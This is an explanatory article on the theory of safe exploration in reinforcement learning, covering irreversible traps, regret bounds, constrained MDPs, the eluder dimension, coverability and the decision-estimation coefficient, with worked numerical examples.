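# Structural assumptions that make provably safe exploration possible for general agents

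## Why exploration guarantees fail when mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, observes the results, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An agent that starts out ignorant has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Safe exploration is the problem of doing this without causing serious harm.

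Researchers have proved that agents will learn to act well in many kinds of environment, and have bounded how long the learning takes. Most of these proofs assume that the agent can make up for any mistake later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. It is reasonable for board games and simulators, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

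### Basic concepts

The simplest setting is the bandit, named after the slot machine. On each round the agent picks one of several actions, or "arms", and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.7 and arm B gives 0.5. Regret is how much less reward an agent collects over a run than a reference policy would, here the policy of always pulling A. An agent that pulls B 100 times in 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100 × 0.2 = 20. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

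A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states. The agent's action determines its reward and, perhaps with some randomness, the state in which it acts next. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery level. Driving away from the charger brings no immediate reward but changes what the robot can do in an hour. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state, such as "return to the charger if the battery is below 20 percent, otherwise fetch the nearest parcel." Many proofs divide time into episodes of fixed length, after which the environment returns to a starting state, as when a new game begins.

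Sample complexity is the number of interactions an agent needs to find a policy within a given distance of the best one. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 738 pulls of a bandit arm are enough to estimate its mean to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. An agent that pulls each of two arms that many times and keeps the one with the higher average will probably end up within 0.1 of the best. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of pulls needed.

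In large problems, a learner cannot learn each case separately, so it works with a function class, the set of candidate models it considers possible. Realizability is the assumption that the true model is in this class. For example, a learner choosing drug doses might consider only models in which the benefit rises linearly with the dose. If the real benefit collapses above some dose, realizability fails, and data from low doses will make the learner increasingly confident in the false belief that the benefit keeps rising.

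The last two concepts, optimism and pessimism, are ways to choose an action given the candidates that remain. Suppose an agent knows that arm A's average reward is about 0.6, but has pulled arm B only a few times, so B's average could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. An optimistic agent values B at 0.9, the highest figure that fits the data, and tries it, while a pessimistic agent values B at 0.2 and stays with A.

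Optimism is behind most of the classical guarantees, and Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, sketch why it works. The agent collects every MDP consistent with its observations, picks the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that MDP. Write λ* for the best average reward the real environment allows, λ′ for the reward the agent imagines, and λ for the reward its policy really earns. The loss per step is

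λ* − λ = (λ* − λ′) + (λ′ − λ).

As long as the true MDP is among the candidates, the imagined reward is at least as high as the best real one, so the first bracket is zero or negative. The remaining term is the amount by which the imagined reward exceeds the reward the agent actually receives. It can stay large only while the agent visits parts of the environment about which it has little data, and each such visit adds data about them.

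*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) restates the regret bound for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm from 2010, which is of order D·S·√(A·T). S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. D is the diameter, the expected travel time under the fastest policy between the two states that are hardest to connect. With 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 5, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is about 0.07 per step after a million steps and 0.007 after a hundred million. If even one state has no way back, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

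### The Heaven or Hell problem

An agent stands before two doors that look the same. Behind one is Heaven, a room where it will receive a reward of 1 at every step forever. Behind the other is a room where it will receive 0 forever. Neither room has an exit. The agent does not know which of two possible worlds it is in, one with Heaven on the left or one with Heaven on the right.

Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability p. Its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)·T if Heaven is on the left and p·T if Heaven is on the right. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more for any p. With T = 1,000, tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 500 in both worlds, while p = 0.9 gives 100 if Heaven is on the left and 900 if it is on the right. Running for longer does not help, because the agent learns where Heaven is only after making a choice it cannot undo, so its expected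 regret grows in proportion to T.

Osband and Van Roy make the same point about expected regret. If each door is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm has expected regret below T/2, even if it knows everything else about the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) traces the example to 2005 work by Marcus Hutter and concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable, in the sense that no agent can have sublinear regret in every environment. Having good reason to favor one door lowers the expected regret, but it still grows linearly with T. An agent that is rightly 99 percent sure of the left door still expects to lose T/100.

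Neither optimism nor pessimism solves this problem. An optimistic agent assumes that each door leads to Heaven, and a pessimistic agent assumes that each leads to Hell, so neither has a reason to prefer one door over the other. Suppose the agent can also stay outside for a reward of 0.3 per step. A pessimistic agent does so and never enters Hell, but it learns nothing and has a regret of 0.7·T.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a close variant of the example to define a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent reaches it. In this version, one action gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent repeats it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions' effects.

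### How standard theory makes errors recoverable

Proofs of sublinear regret have to rule out environments like the two-door example, and the usual assumptions all do this by limiting how much reward an agent can lose from one mistake.

In a bandit, bounded rewards limit the loss from any one mistake, because choices do not affect later rounds. If the doors were two arms, opening the wrong one would lose a single reward, and the expected regret would be 1/2 for any T. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) shows what can happen without this bound. On each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The possible loss grows with the input's distance from familiar cases. If those distances have an infinite average, there is a reward function for which every algorithm that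 commits on the first round regardless of the input has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms do this because they start by pulling every arm once.

Caution does not protect the agent in all cases either. Liaw and Plaut consider inputs that all lie at distance T from anything familiar, where committing either always yields a reward of 1 or yields 1 − L·T, with L the rate at which rewards can fall. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment in the bad case loses 999, and never committing in the good case forgoes 1,000. The agent faces the same dilemma as in Heaven or Hell, but in a setting without states.

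Resets have the same effect in MDPs. If the 1,000 steps before the two doors are divided into 100 episodes of 10 steps, with the agent back outside at the start of each, its regret is at most 10, and 5 on average, because after the first episode it knows which door is right. A video game can actually be reset in this way. Kosoy points out that some work gets the same effect without a real reset, by comparing the agent in each episode with an optimal policy that starts from wherever the agent's earlier behaviour has left it. An agent in Hell has no further regret by that measure, because no action available to it is better than any other. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to do well on this measure, in sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

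When nothing resets the agent, theorists assume connectivity. An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. Ergodicity is stricter and requires that the agent can reach every state from every other under any policy. If a corridor of 20 steps led from Hell back to the doors, an agent that chose the wrong door would lose about 20 rewards, however long the run, which is why the diameter appears in the bound for UCRL2.

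*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) weakens the condition, but in a way that does little for safety. It allows the state space to include states the agent can never reach, such as a wall in the game Breakout with a hole in the middle and no gap leading to it. Standard optimistic algorithms assign such states the maximum reward, keep trying to reach them, and suffer linear regret. The paper's algorithm avoids this by gradually stopping treating transitions it has never observed as possible. The paper still assumes that the agent starts among states that are all reachable from one another, so the agent can return from anywhere it can go, and the result does not cover mistakes that cannot be undone.

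Leike gives the most general form of the assumption, which applies even to environments without a manageable set of states. Compare an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that has acted as badly as possible for t − 1 steps and only then switches to the optimal policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between what the two can still expect to earn shrinks to zero as t grows. Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, under some conditions on how the agent discounts future rewards, asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected shortfall from the best it could do from its present situation vanishes over time. The discounting matters because a 20-step detour barely affects an agent that plans thousands of steps ahead but is ruinous to one that plans only ten. With a fixed planning horizon, even a well-connected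 environment can therefore fail to be recoverable. Without recoverability, asymptotic optimality is a dubious goal, since an agent inside a trap meets it trivially and an agent outside has to keep testing possible traps until one destroys or incapacitates it.

Developers can do the dangerous learning in a simulator or a laboratory, where the environment can be reset. A simulator is adequate for an agent with a narrow range of tasks, but it seems inadequate for one with a wide range. Kosoy points out that a simulation may not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world for tasks such as flying a spacecraft or performing surgery. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after deployment.

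### Four strengths of safety requirement

Theorists usually separate safety from reward by adding a second signal, called a cost, and a limit on it, which gives a constrained MDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the limit. For learning, the most important question is how much the agent may violate the limit before it has learned, and it helps to distinguish four levels of strictness. A delivery drone that should use at most 10 units of energy per flight can illustrate them.

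The weakest requirement is that total violation grow more slowly than time, which can be read laxly or strictly. Suppose the drone has a limit of 10 units per flight and is expected to use 14 on one flight and 6 on the next. On the lax reading, the +4 and −4 cancel, so there is no violation. On the strict reading, only the excess counts, so the violation is 4. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this lax practice error cancellation. They note that it affected every previously known regret bound for primal-dual algorithms, a popular family that penalize violations and adjust the penalty as they learn. They also give the first such algorithm with sublinear regret on the strict reading, with a bound of order T^0.93, where T is the number of episodes. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained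 MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reduced the bound to order √T. Over a million episodes, constants aside, this lowers the bound on total excess from roughly 380,000 units to 1,000. But √T still grows without bound, so the drone may keep violating its limit forever, though less and less often or by smaller and smaller amounts.

A stronger requirement is that the policy meet its constraints in expectation in every episode during learning. A single episode can still violate a constraint, because the requirement applies only to the average over possible outcomes. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses this leeway to explore. Suppose the drone has a safe baseline policy, a known route that uses at most 6 units, and an untested route that could use up to 26 on the most pessimistic reading of the data. Flying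 the known route with probability 0.8 and the untested one with probability 0.2 gives an expected use of at most 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 26 = 10, which is within the limit. The policy therefore meets the requirement, even though the drone takes a route not known to be safe on one flight in five, on average.

The scheme depends on slack, the margin by which the baseline meets its constraints. If the known route used 9.9 units, the drone could try the untested one on only about one flight in 160. Zuo and Stradi prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Let d be the baseline's slack and ρ the largest slack that any policy attains. No algorithm that satisfies its constraints in every episode can guarantee regret below the order of √T/ρ + 1/(d·ρ), and their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

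A hard constraint must hold at every step during learning, with high probability. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, show that it can be written as a special case of the episode-wise requirement by penalizing any unsafe step and setting the limit on the total penalty to zero. This formulation is correct, but it leaves no slack, because even a policy that never does anything unsafe can only meet the limit, not go below it. Under the mixing rule, the agent therefore follows the baseline every time.

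Hard constraints also force the agent to look ahead. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) distinguishes unsafe actions from unsafe states, in which every available action risks breaking the limit. For example, a drone that has flown too far to return on its remaining battery has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. The paper's algorithm therefore needs two pieces of prior knowledge: a set of transitions known to be safe, without which the agent could not get through even the first episode, and a list of the states that could follow each action.

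The most demanding requirement is never to enter a trap. Under a hard constraint, the agent can measure the quantity being limited, and readings close to the limit may warn it. A trap may give no warning before the agent is inside. A delivery drone that lands in a walled courtyard from which it cannot take off will make no more deliveries, even if it stayed within its energy limit throughout. Wachi and colleagues mention one substitute, a 2012 algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that requires the agent to be able to return to its initial safe state. This requirement keeps the agent out of both Hell and Heaven, since neither room has an exit.

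At the three stricter levels, the agent needs some knowledge before it starts, whether from a safe baseline or from a mentor it can ask. But the agent also needs a way to work out where it can safely go from a safe starting point. Without one, it stays outside the two doors, collecting 0.3 per step. To do better, it must eventually take an action it has never taken, and it can do that safely only if what it has seen elsewhere rules out the harmful possibilities. In the two-door example, it can't rule them out, because nothing it can observe from outside gives it information about what lies behind either door. The question is therefore what must be assumed about an environment, and about the agent's knowledge of it, for the agent to learn from safely gathered data which untried actions are safe.

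## Linear structure and the eluder dimension

The most direct way to learn an MDP is to keep a table with one entry for each state-action pair and fill in each entry using only experience of that pair. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) restates the best regret that any algorithm can guarantee without further assumptions. Ignoring logarithms, it is of order √(H·S·A·T), where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. The average loss per step therefore becomes small only after roughly H·S·A steps. For a robot with 10,000 states, 5 actions and episodes of 100 steps, that is 5 million steps. For the game of Go, which has up to 3^361 board positions, the number of steps has more than 170 digits.

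A table is also a poor basis for safety. The entry for an action stays blank until the agent tries it, so data from other entries can never show that an untried action is safe. A general agent needs structure that lets it draw conclusions about actions it has not taken.

### Why good prediction is not enough

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, generalization comes from limiting the function class. With N candidate functions, the amount of data needed typically grows only with log N. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a simple example to show that an agent that has to act can't count on this. In a version of that example, a padlock has a million possible codes, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the one that opens it. Each candidate function is a "needle" that equals 1 for one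 code and 0 for all the others. Log N is about 14, but an agent needs half a million attempts on average to find the right code, and no method does better.

The same functions are very easy to learn in the supervised setting. Russo and Van Roy (2013) point out in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* that the functions' VC dimension, the standard measure of difficulty for supervised learning, is only 1. A program that predicts failure for every code is wrong about one code in a million. Prediction is easy because a predictor only has to be right about typical codes, while the agent has to find the one that works.

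### Defining the eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy proposed a measure that captures this difference. Take a function class F and a tolerance ε. An action a is ε-dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of functions f and g in F that satisfies

√( Σᵢ (f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfies |f(a) − g(a)| ≤ ε. In other words, any two candidates that nearly agree on the earlier actions also nearly agree on a, so results from the earlier actions settle the value of a to within ε. Otherwise, a is ε-independent of them, and its result can still come as a surprise.

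The eluder dimension of F at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of the ones before it. The name refers to an imaginary opponent who chooses the actions to keep the agent uncertain for as long as possible.

For K needles and any ε below 1, action 1 can surprise the agent because needles 1 and 2 give different values on it. Action 2 can too, because needles 2 and 3 both give 0 on action 1 but differ on action 2. The same argument applies to each action up to K − 1. Action K is not independent of the earlier actions, because K − 1 failures leave only one needle. The eluder dimension is therefore K − 1, which Russo and Van Roy round to K.

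Linear functions behave very differently. Suppose a drug's effect is its dose times an unknown slope, with doses between 0 and 1 and slopes between −1 and 1. Let ε be 0.1. Two slopes differ by at most 2, so their predictions for a dose of 0.05 or less differ by at most 0.1, and the first independent dose must be larger than 0.05. After that, a dose is independent only if its square exceeds the sum of the squares of all earlier doses. This sum at least doubles with every new dose, so the longest possible sequence has ten doses. With ε = 0.01, it has 17. Dividing ε by ten adds only seven doses, which is why the general formula contains a logarithm.

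A linear class describes each action by d numbers, called features, and predicts a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Russo and Van Roy bound its eluder dimension by tracking a determinant that measures how thoroughly the data cover the d directions in feature space. Each independent action multiplies this determinant by at least 3/2, so it grows exponentially with the number of independent actions. But k actions of bounded size can raise it to at most roughly (k/d)^d, which limits how many of them can be independent. The eluder dimension is therefore at most of order d·log(1/ε). If the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, their inequality bounds the eluder dimension by 225 for ten features and ε = 0.1, even if the agent has infinitely many actions. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound of the same order.

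Some richer classes also have manageable eluder dimensions. Wang and colleagues list quadratic functions of the features, whose dimension is of order d²·log(1/ε), and generalized linear functions, which pass a weighted sum through an increasing curve. The dimension of generalized linear functions is the linear value multiplied by r², where r is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest.

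Li and colleagues also show that a class of functions can have a small eluder dimension without being close to linear. In one example, a light is controlled by 40 switches, and whether it is on depends on whether an even or odd number of switches in some hidden subset is on. The class of all such rules, one for each possible subset, has an eluder dimension of at most 40, but expressing it as a generalized linear model takes at least 2^20 − 1 features, or about a million. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that guarantees based on the eluder dimension apply well beyond linear and generalized linear models.

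### From surprises to regret

The eluder dimension limits how often an optimistic agent can be badly wrong. The argument below follows Foster and Rakhlin and applies to a bandit whose true reward function is one of N candidates.

On each round, the agent finds the candidate with the smallest total squared error on the data so far and keeps every candidate whose error is within B = 8·log(N/δ) of that minimum. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function is among the candidates kept in every round, and each kept candidate's squared differences from it on past actions sum to at most 4B. The agent then takes the action with the highest reward under any kept candidate.

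As in the argument for optimism in MDPs, the regret on each round is then at most the imagined reward minus the real one. Here that difference is the width of the confidence interval, the gap between the largest surviving estimate for the chosen action and its real value. The remaining step is to show that the widths shrink.

Suppose the width on some round is more than ε, so that a surviving candidate differs from the truth by more than ε on the chosen action. Suppose also that the chosen action is ε-dependent on each of M separate groups of earlier actions. By the definition of dependence, the candidate's squared differences from the truth add up to more than ε² within each group. The total across groups can't exceed 4B, so M is at most 4B/ε².

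Now take only the actions from rounds with a width above ε, and sort them one by one into groups, always placing an action in a group it is independent of. No group can hold more actions than the eluder dimension. If there were too many wide rounds, the groups would fill up, and some action would depend on more than 4B/ε² of them, which is impossible. The number of rounds with a width above ε is therefore at most

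(4B/ε² + 1) × (eluder dimension at scale ε).

Sorting the rounds from widest to narrowest and adding up the widths turns this count into a regret bound of order √(dimension × B × T). The bound does not contain the number of actions. For a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and a dimension of 20 at the relevant scale, B is about 147, and the proof limits the average loss per round to about 0.24 after a million rounds and 0.024 after a hundred million.

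These figures are conservative. Russo and Van Roy simulated a linear problem with ten features and 100 actions for 1,000 rounds, averaging results over 5,000 trials. An optimistic algorithm with provable confidence sets had a regret of 339.7. Posterior sampling, which draws a reward function at random according to its current probability and takes the best action for it, had a regret of 97.5. An optimistic algorithm with hand-tuned confidence intervals had a regret of 68.9, so much of the first algorithm's regret came from intervals wider than the problem required.

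A regret bound of order √T allows an agent to keep making errors of a given size forever, though increasingly rarely. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) gives a bandit algorithm that avoids this. With high probability, for every ε at once, the algorithm makes only finitely many choices that fall short of the best by more than ε, on the order of (eluder dimension × log class size)/ε².

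None of these results limits the damage from a single surprise. The two doors of Heaven or Hell amount to two needles, with an eluder dimension of 1, so the agent can be surprised only once, but that surprise can trap it. When the unknown function is a safety constraint, each surprise is a possible violation, so bounding the number of surprises does not guarantee that a hard constraint holds. The notion of dependence can still help, because it identifies untried actions whose values the agent can already infer from the actions it has taken.

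### Extensions to sequential problems

In an MDP, the agent has to estimate the value of an action, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on. It never observes this value directly, but it can check whether a candidate value function is consistent with itself. If the candidate predicts 10 for the current action, the reward is 2 and the candidate predicts 7 for the next state, then the first prediction differs by 1 from the sum 2 + 7 = 9. The average of this difference is called the Bellman error, and it is zero everywhere for the true optimal value function.

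Foster and Rakhlin note that realizability alone is not enough for efficient learning in this setting. Wang and colleagues add a completeness assumption, which requires that for any assignment of values to next states, the function class contain the function that gives the immediate reward plus the expected next value. Under this assumption, they prove a regret bound that grows with √T, is polynomial in H and in a measure based on the eluder dimension, and does not depend directly on the number of states. The assumption is demanding because it covers every assignment of values, including those that correspond to no policy.

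The eluder dimension depends only on the function class, so it is no lower when the environment is simpler than the class suggests. Bellman rank, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2017, also depends on the environment and can be lower in a simpler one. It is defined using a grid for each step, with a row for each policy the agent might use to reach that step and a column for each candidate value function. Each cell holds the candidate's average Bellman error in the states that the policy reaches, when the candidate chooses the action at that step. The rank of a grid is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can reproduce all the others, and the Bellman rank is the largest such rank at any step. If a grid has rank 5, a candidate with zero average error under five well-chosen policies has zero average error under every policy in the grid.

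Suppose a robot sees camera images, but its movements and rewards depend only on which of 50 rooms it is in. Each cell of the grid is a sum over rooms of the probability of being in that room times the candidate's average error there. The grid's rank is therefore at most 50, even if the robot never sees the same image twice. Tabular MDPs with few states also have low Bellman rank, as do linear MDPs, whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. But the guarantee concerns only the amount of data, and Wang and colleagues point out that the algorithms based on Bellman rank are not computationally efficient.

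Jin and colleagues combined Bellman rank and the eluder dimension in 2021. Their Bellman eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of distributions over states and actions in which each distribution can reveal a Bellman error in some candidate value function that looked nearly correct on all the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues explain that it covers problems where either the Bellman rank or the eluder dimension is low, but not model-based problems, where the candidates are models of the environment. An example of a model-based problem is an environment whose transition probabilities are an unknown mixture of several known simulators.

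Bilinear classes, which Du and colleagues introduced in the same year, do include this example. In a bilinear class, a candidate's error under a policy must equal the inner product of two vectors, one determined by the candidate and the other by the policy. The error need not be a Bellman error, as long as the agent can use data from one policy to estimate it for every candidate. Bilinear classes also contain the problems with low Bellman rank and those with low witness rank, a model-based counterpart that is never larger than the Bellman rank. But some nonlinear value functions have a low eluder dimension without having this product form. Wu and colleagues note that bilinear classes and the problems with low Bellman eluder dimension each include problems that the other excludes.

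All these guarantees are for episodic problems, so they rely on resets. Without resets, the robot would be stuck once it entered a room with no exit, even if the problem had a low Bellman rank.

### Where the eluder dimension breaks down

Neural networks are the most common function class in practice, and even a network with a single ReLU neuron can have a very large eluder dimension. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that with d inputs and a bound R on the size of the weights and offset, the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), which is 10 billion for 20 inputs, R = 2 and ε = 0.05.

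Their proof uses many directions on a sphere, no two of them too close together. For each direction, some setting of the weights and offset makes the neuron output ε in that direction and 0 in all the others. The number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d, and knowing the neuron's outputs in any number of them does not determine its output in the next. The bound for generalized linear functions does not help, because the ReLU's slope is zero for negative inputs, which makes r infinite.

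A large eluder dimension does not prove that a problem is hard. Suppose we reverse the rewards in the needle problem, so that K − 1 actions give a reward of 1 and a single unknown action gives 0. The differences between candidates stay the same size, so the eluder dimension is still K − 1. But an agent can pick any action and switch if the reward is 0, so its total regret is at most 1. Foster and Rakhlin likewise call the exponential eluder dimension of a ReLU neuron too pessimistic, and show that a different algorithm can do better on that class.

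Foster and Rakhlin's "cheating code" example shows that optimism itself can be at fault. The example has about a million ordinary arms, plus 20 arms whose rewards never exceed 0 but whose average rewards encode the number of the best arm in binary. An agent that pulls each of these 20 arms a few times knows which arm to choose from then on. An optimistic agent never pulls them, because no model still consistent with its data gives them a high reward, so it has to search the ordinary arms one by one. Posterior sampling fails in the same way. Foster and Rakhlin therefore use a different measure, the decision-estimation coefficient, which accounts for the value of giving up some reward for information.

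Thresholds are a third case, and they bear directly on safety. Suppose a drug becomes harmful at some unknown level among 1,000 doses, or is never harmful. Li and colleagues show that such a class has an eluder dimension of 1,000, although an agent that keeps halving the range can find the threshold in ten tests. The longest sequence of surprises starts at the lowest dose and goes up one step at a time, since a harmless dose 6 does not rule out harm at dose 7. A cautious doctor would raise the dose in the same order. Halving is much faster, but it starts at dose 500, which may already be harmful.

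### Localised eluder dimension

In 2026, researchers refined the measure for problems in which good actions rarely incur a loss. If the best treatment harms 1 percent of patients, an agent should be able to learn with much less regret than if the treatment harmed half, because outcomes under good treatments vary little. A first-order bound captures this by replacing √n, where n is the number of rounds, with √(n·c), where c is the average loss of the best action. With c = 0.01, the main term shrinks by a factor of ten.

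*Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard analysis can lose this advantage. It studies logistic models, which use a sigmoid curve to convert a weighted sum between −S and S into a probability. Near −S, where costs are rare, the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about e^(−S). The paper proves that the ordinary eluder dimension of the associated losses can grow exponentially with S. Since the best cost may be about e^(−S), the two factors can cancel. However, the exponent in the proven lower bound is the smaller of S and d − 1, divided by 4,300, so the bound becomes large only when S and d are both very large.

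Their localised eluder dimension counts only surprises below a chosen size, which limits the analysis to candidates already close to the truth. For a small enough cutoff, the dimension is again of order d times a logarithm, with no exponential factor. The larger surprises go into a separate term, which still contains e^S but grows only logarithmically with n. Earlier work achieved a similar result with a warm-up phase of carefully designed experiments. Bakhtiari and colleagues need no such phase, which matters in an MDP because the agent can't jump to an arbitrary state to test it. They also extend the method to episodic problems, where theirs is the first bound of this kind with no exponential factor in the main term.

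*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) adapts the eluder idea differently, using a coefficient that measures accumulated squared uncertainty and is closely related to the eluder dimension.

For safety, the separate term in the localised bound matters as much as the main one. It becomes negligible over a long enough run, but it allows a number of harmful mistakes that grows with e^S, and the bound doesn't prevent them from happening at the start. If each mistake harms a patient, an agent could meet the guarantee and still do most of its harm while learning.

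## Coverability and the decision-estimation coefficient

An environment can be easy to explore even when the eluder dimension of the agent's function class is huge, for example because every route passes through the same few places. Coverability measures this kind of ease. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is more general and weighs the reward an agent gives up now against the information it gains.

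### Coverability

Coverability comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and cannot try anything itself. For example, a hospital might learn a treatment policy from old patient records. The records are useful only if they contain enough of the situations that the new policy would create. Suppose the policy gives a certain drug at a certain stage of illness to 30 percent of patients, and this combination makes up 1 percent of the records. The ratio of the two percentages is 30, and the hospital needs more records when this ratio is larger.

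Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, turn this ratio into a property of the environment. Let d_h^π(x, a) be the probability that an agent following policy π is in state x and takes action a at step h of an episode. Let μ_h be a distribution over state-action pairs at that step. Coverability is

C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h, x, a of d_h^π(x, a) / μ_h(x, a).

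Coverability is the worst ratio when someone who knows the environment perfectly chooses the best data distribution μ. The agent does not need to know μ.

Xie and colleagues prove that coverability equals a simpler quantity, which they call cumulative reachability:

C_cov = max over h of Σ_(x,a) max over π of d_h^π(x, a).

Coverability at a given step is the smallest C such that, for some distribution μ, no policy reaches any state-action pair with probability greater than C times the pair's probability under μ. It equals R, the sum over all pairs of the highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair. Choosing μ proportional to these highest probabilities achieves C = R. No μ allows a smaller C, because C·μ must be at least the highest probability for every pair, and since μ sums to 1, adding over all pairs gives C ≥ R.

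Coverability is easy to compute from the sum in simple cases. Suppose an agent chooses among A actions at each of H steps, and every sequence of choices leads to a different leaf of a tree. The last step has A^(H−1) states with A actions each. Some policy reaches each of these A^H state-action pairs with certainty, so each pair adds 1 to the sum, and coverability is A^H, or 9,765,625 with 5 actions and 10 steps.

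Suppose the robot that sees endlessly varied camera images of 50 rooms has 4 actions. The probability of seeing a particular image is the probability of being in its room times the probability that the room produces that image. For any one action, the highest probabilities for all the images of a room therefore add up to at most 1. Coverability is at most 50 × 4 = 200, however many images there are.

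Irrelevant noise does not change coverability. Suppose the robot can see a television programme but not influence it. Xie and colleagues show that coverability depends only on the part of the state that the robot can affect, but the Bellman eluder dimension can grow in proportion to the number of possible programmes. The Bellman eluder dimension uses average Bellman errors, so an overestimate during one programme can cancel an underestimate during another. The analysis based on coverability uses squared errors, which cannot cancel.

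### What the coverability bound requires

Xie and colleagues analyse GOLF, an optimistic algorithm that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1, GOLF's regret over T episodes is at most of order H·√(C_cov·T·log|F|), ignoring further logarithmic factors, where |F| is the number of candidate value functions. For the robot, with 10 steps per episode and a million candidates, the bound averages about 0.53 per episode over a million episodes and 0.053 over a hundred million, ignoring constants.

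Besides low coverability, this result requires that the environment reset after each episode and that F satisfy a completeness condition. The condition is weaker than Wang and colleagues' completeness assumption because it covers only the next-step values of candidates in F, but it is still hard to guarantee. Xie and colleagues know of no general way to build a class that satisfies it for the robot with the television. In 2022 they left open whether realizability could replace the condition.

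The proof divides learning about each state-action pair into two phases. In the first, the agent's past policies have given the pair too little total probability for a reliable estimate, so the error there can be as large as 1. Coverability limits the sum of these early errors to 2·C_cov for each step of the episode, or 400 for the robot. In the second phase, the accumulated data keep the errors small. The bound on the early phase relies on no error counting for more than 1, so it does not limit the harm from an early visit that wrecks the robot.

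### The DEC as a game

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, look for a complexity measure that applies to any problem of learning by acting. In each round, the agent makes a decision π and receives a reward and an observation. A decision is an arm in a bandit and a whole policy in an episodic MDP, where the observation is everything that happens during the episode. A model M gives the distribution of rewards and observations for every decision, and the agent knows a class of models that contains the true one.

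The DEC needs a way to express how easily results can distinguish two models. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which for two lists of probabilities is

D² = Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)².

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 if they are the same and 2 if no outcome is possible under both. It is about 0.01 between a coin that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, so a single toss reveals little about which coin was tossed.

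The agent starts with a reference model M̄, its current guess, and chooses a probability distribution p over decisions. An opponent who knows p then chooses the model M that is worst for the agent. The value of this game is the offset DEC:

dec_γ(M̄) = min over p of max over M of E[ f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) − γ·D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ].

Here f^M(π) is the average reward of decision π under model M, and π_M is the best decision under M. The first two terms are the agent's regret. The last term, scaled by γ, penalizes the opponent for choosing a model whose results would differ from what M̄ predicts. The DEC is small if the agent can choose so that, whichever model is true, it either does well or learns that M̄ is wrong. The DEC of the whole class, dec_γ, is the largest value over reference models.

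Take the padlock with a million codes, and let M̄ be a model in which no code works. Whatever p the agent chooses, some code has a probability of at most one in a million. If the opponent makes that code the right one, the agent's regret is almost 1 and the expected D² is at most two in a million. The value of the game is at least 1 − (1 + 2γ)/1,000,000, which stays above 1/2 until γ reaches about 250,000.

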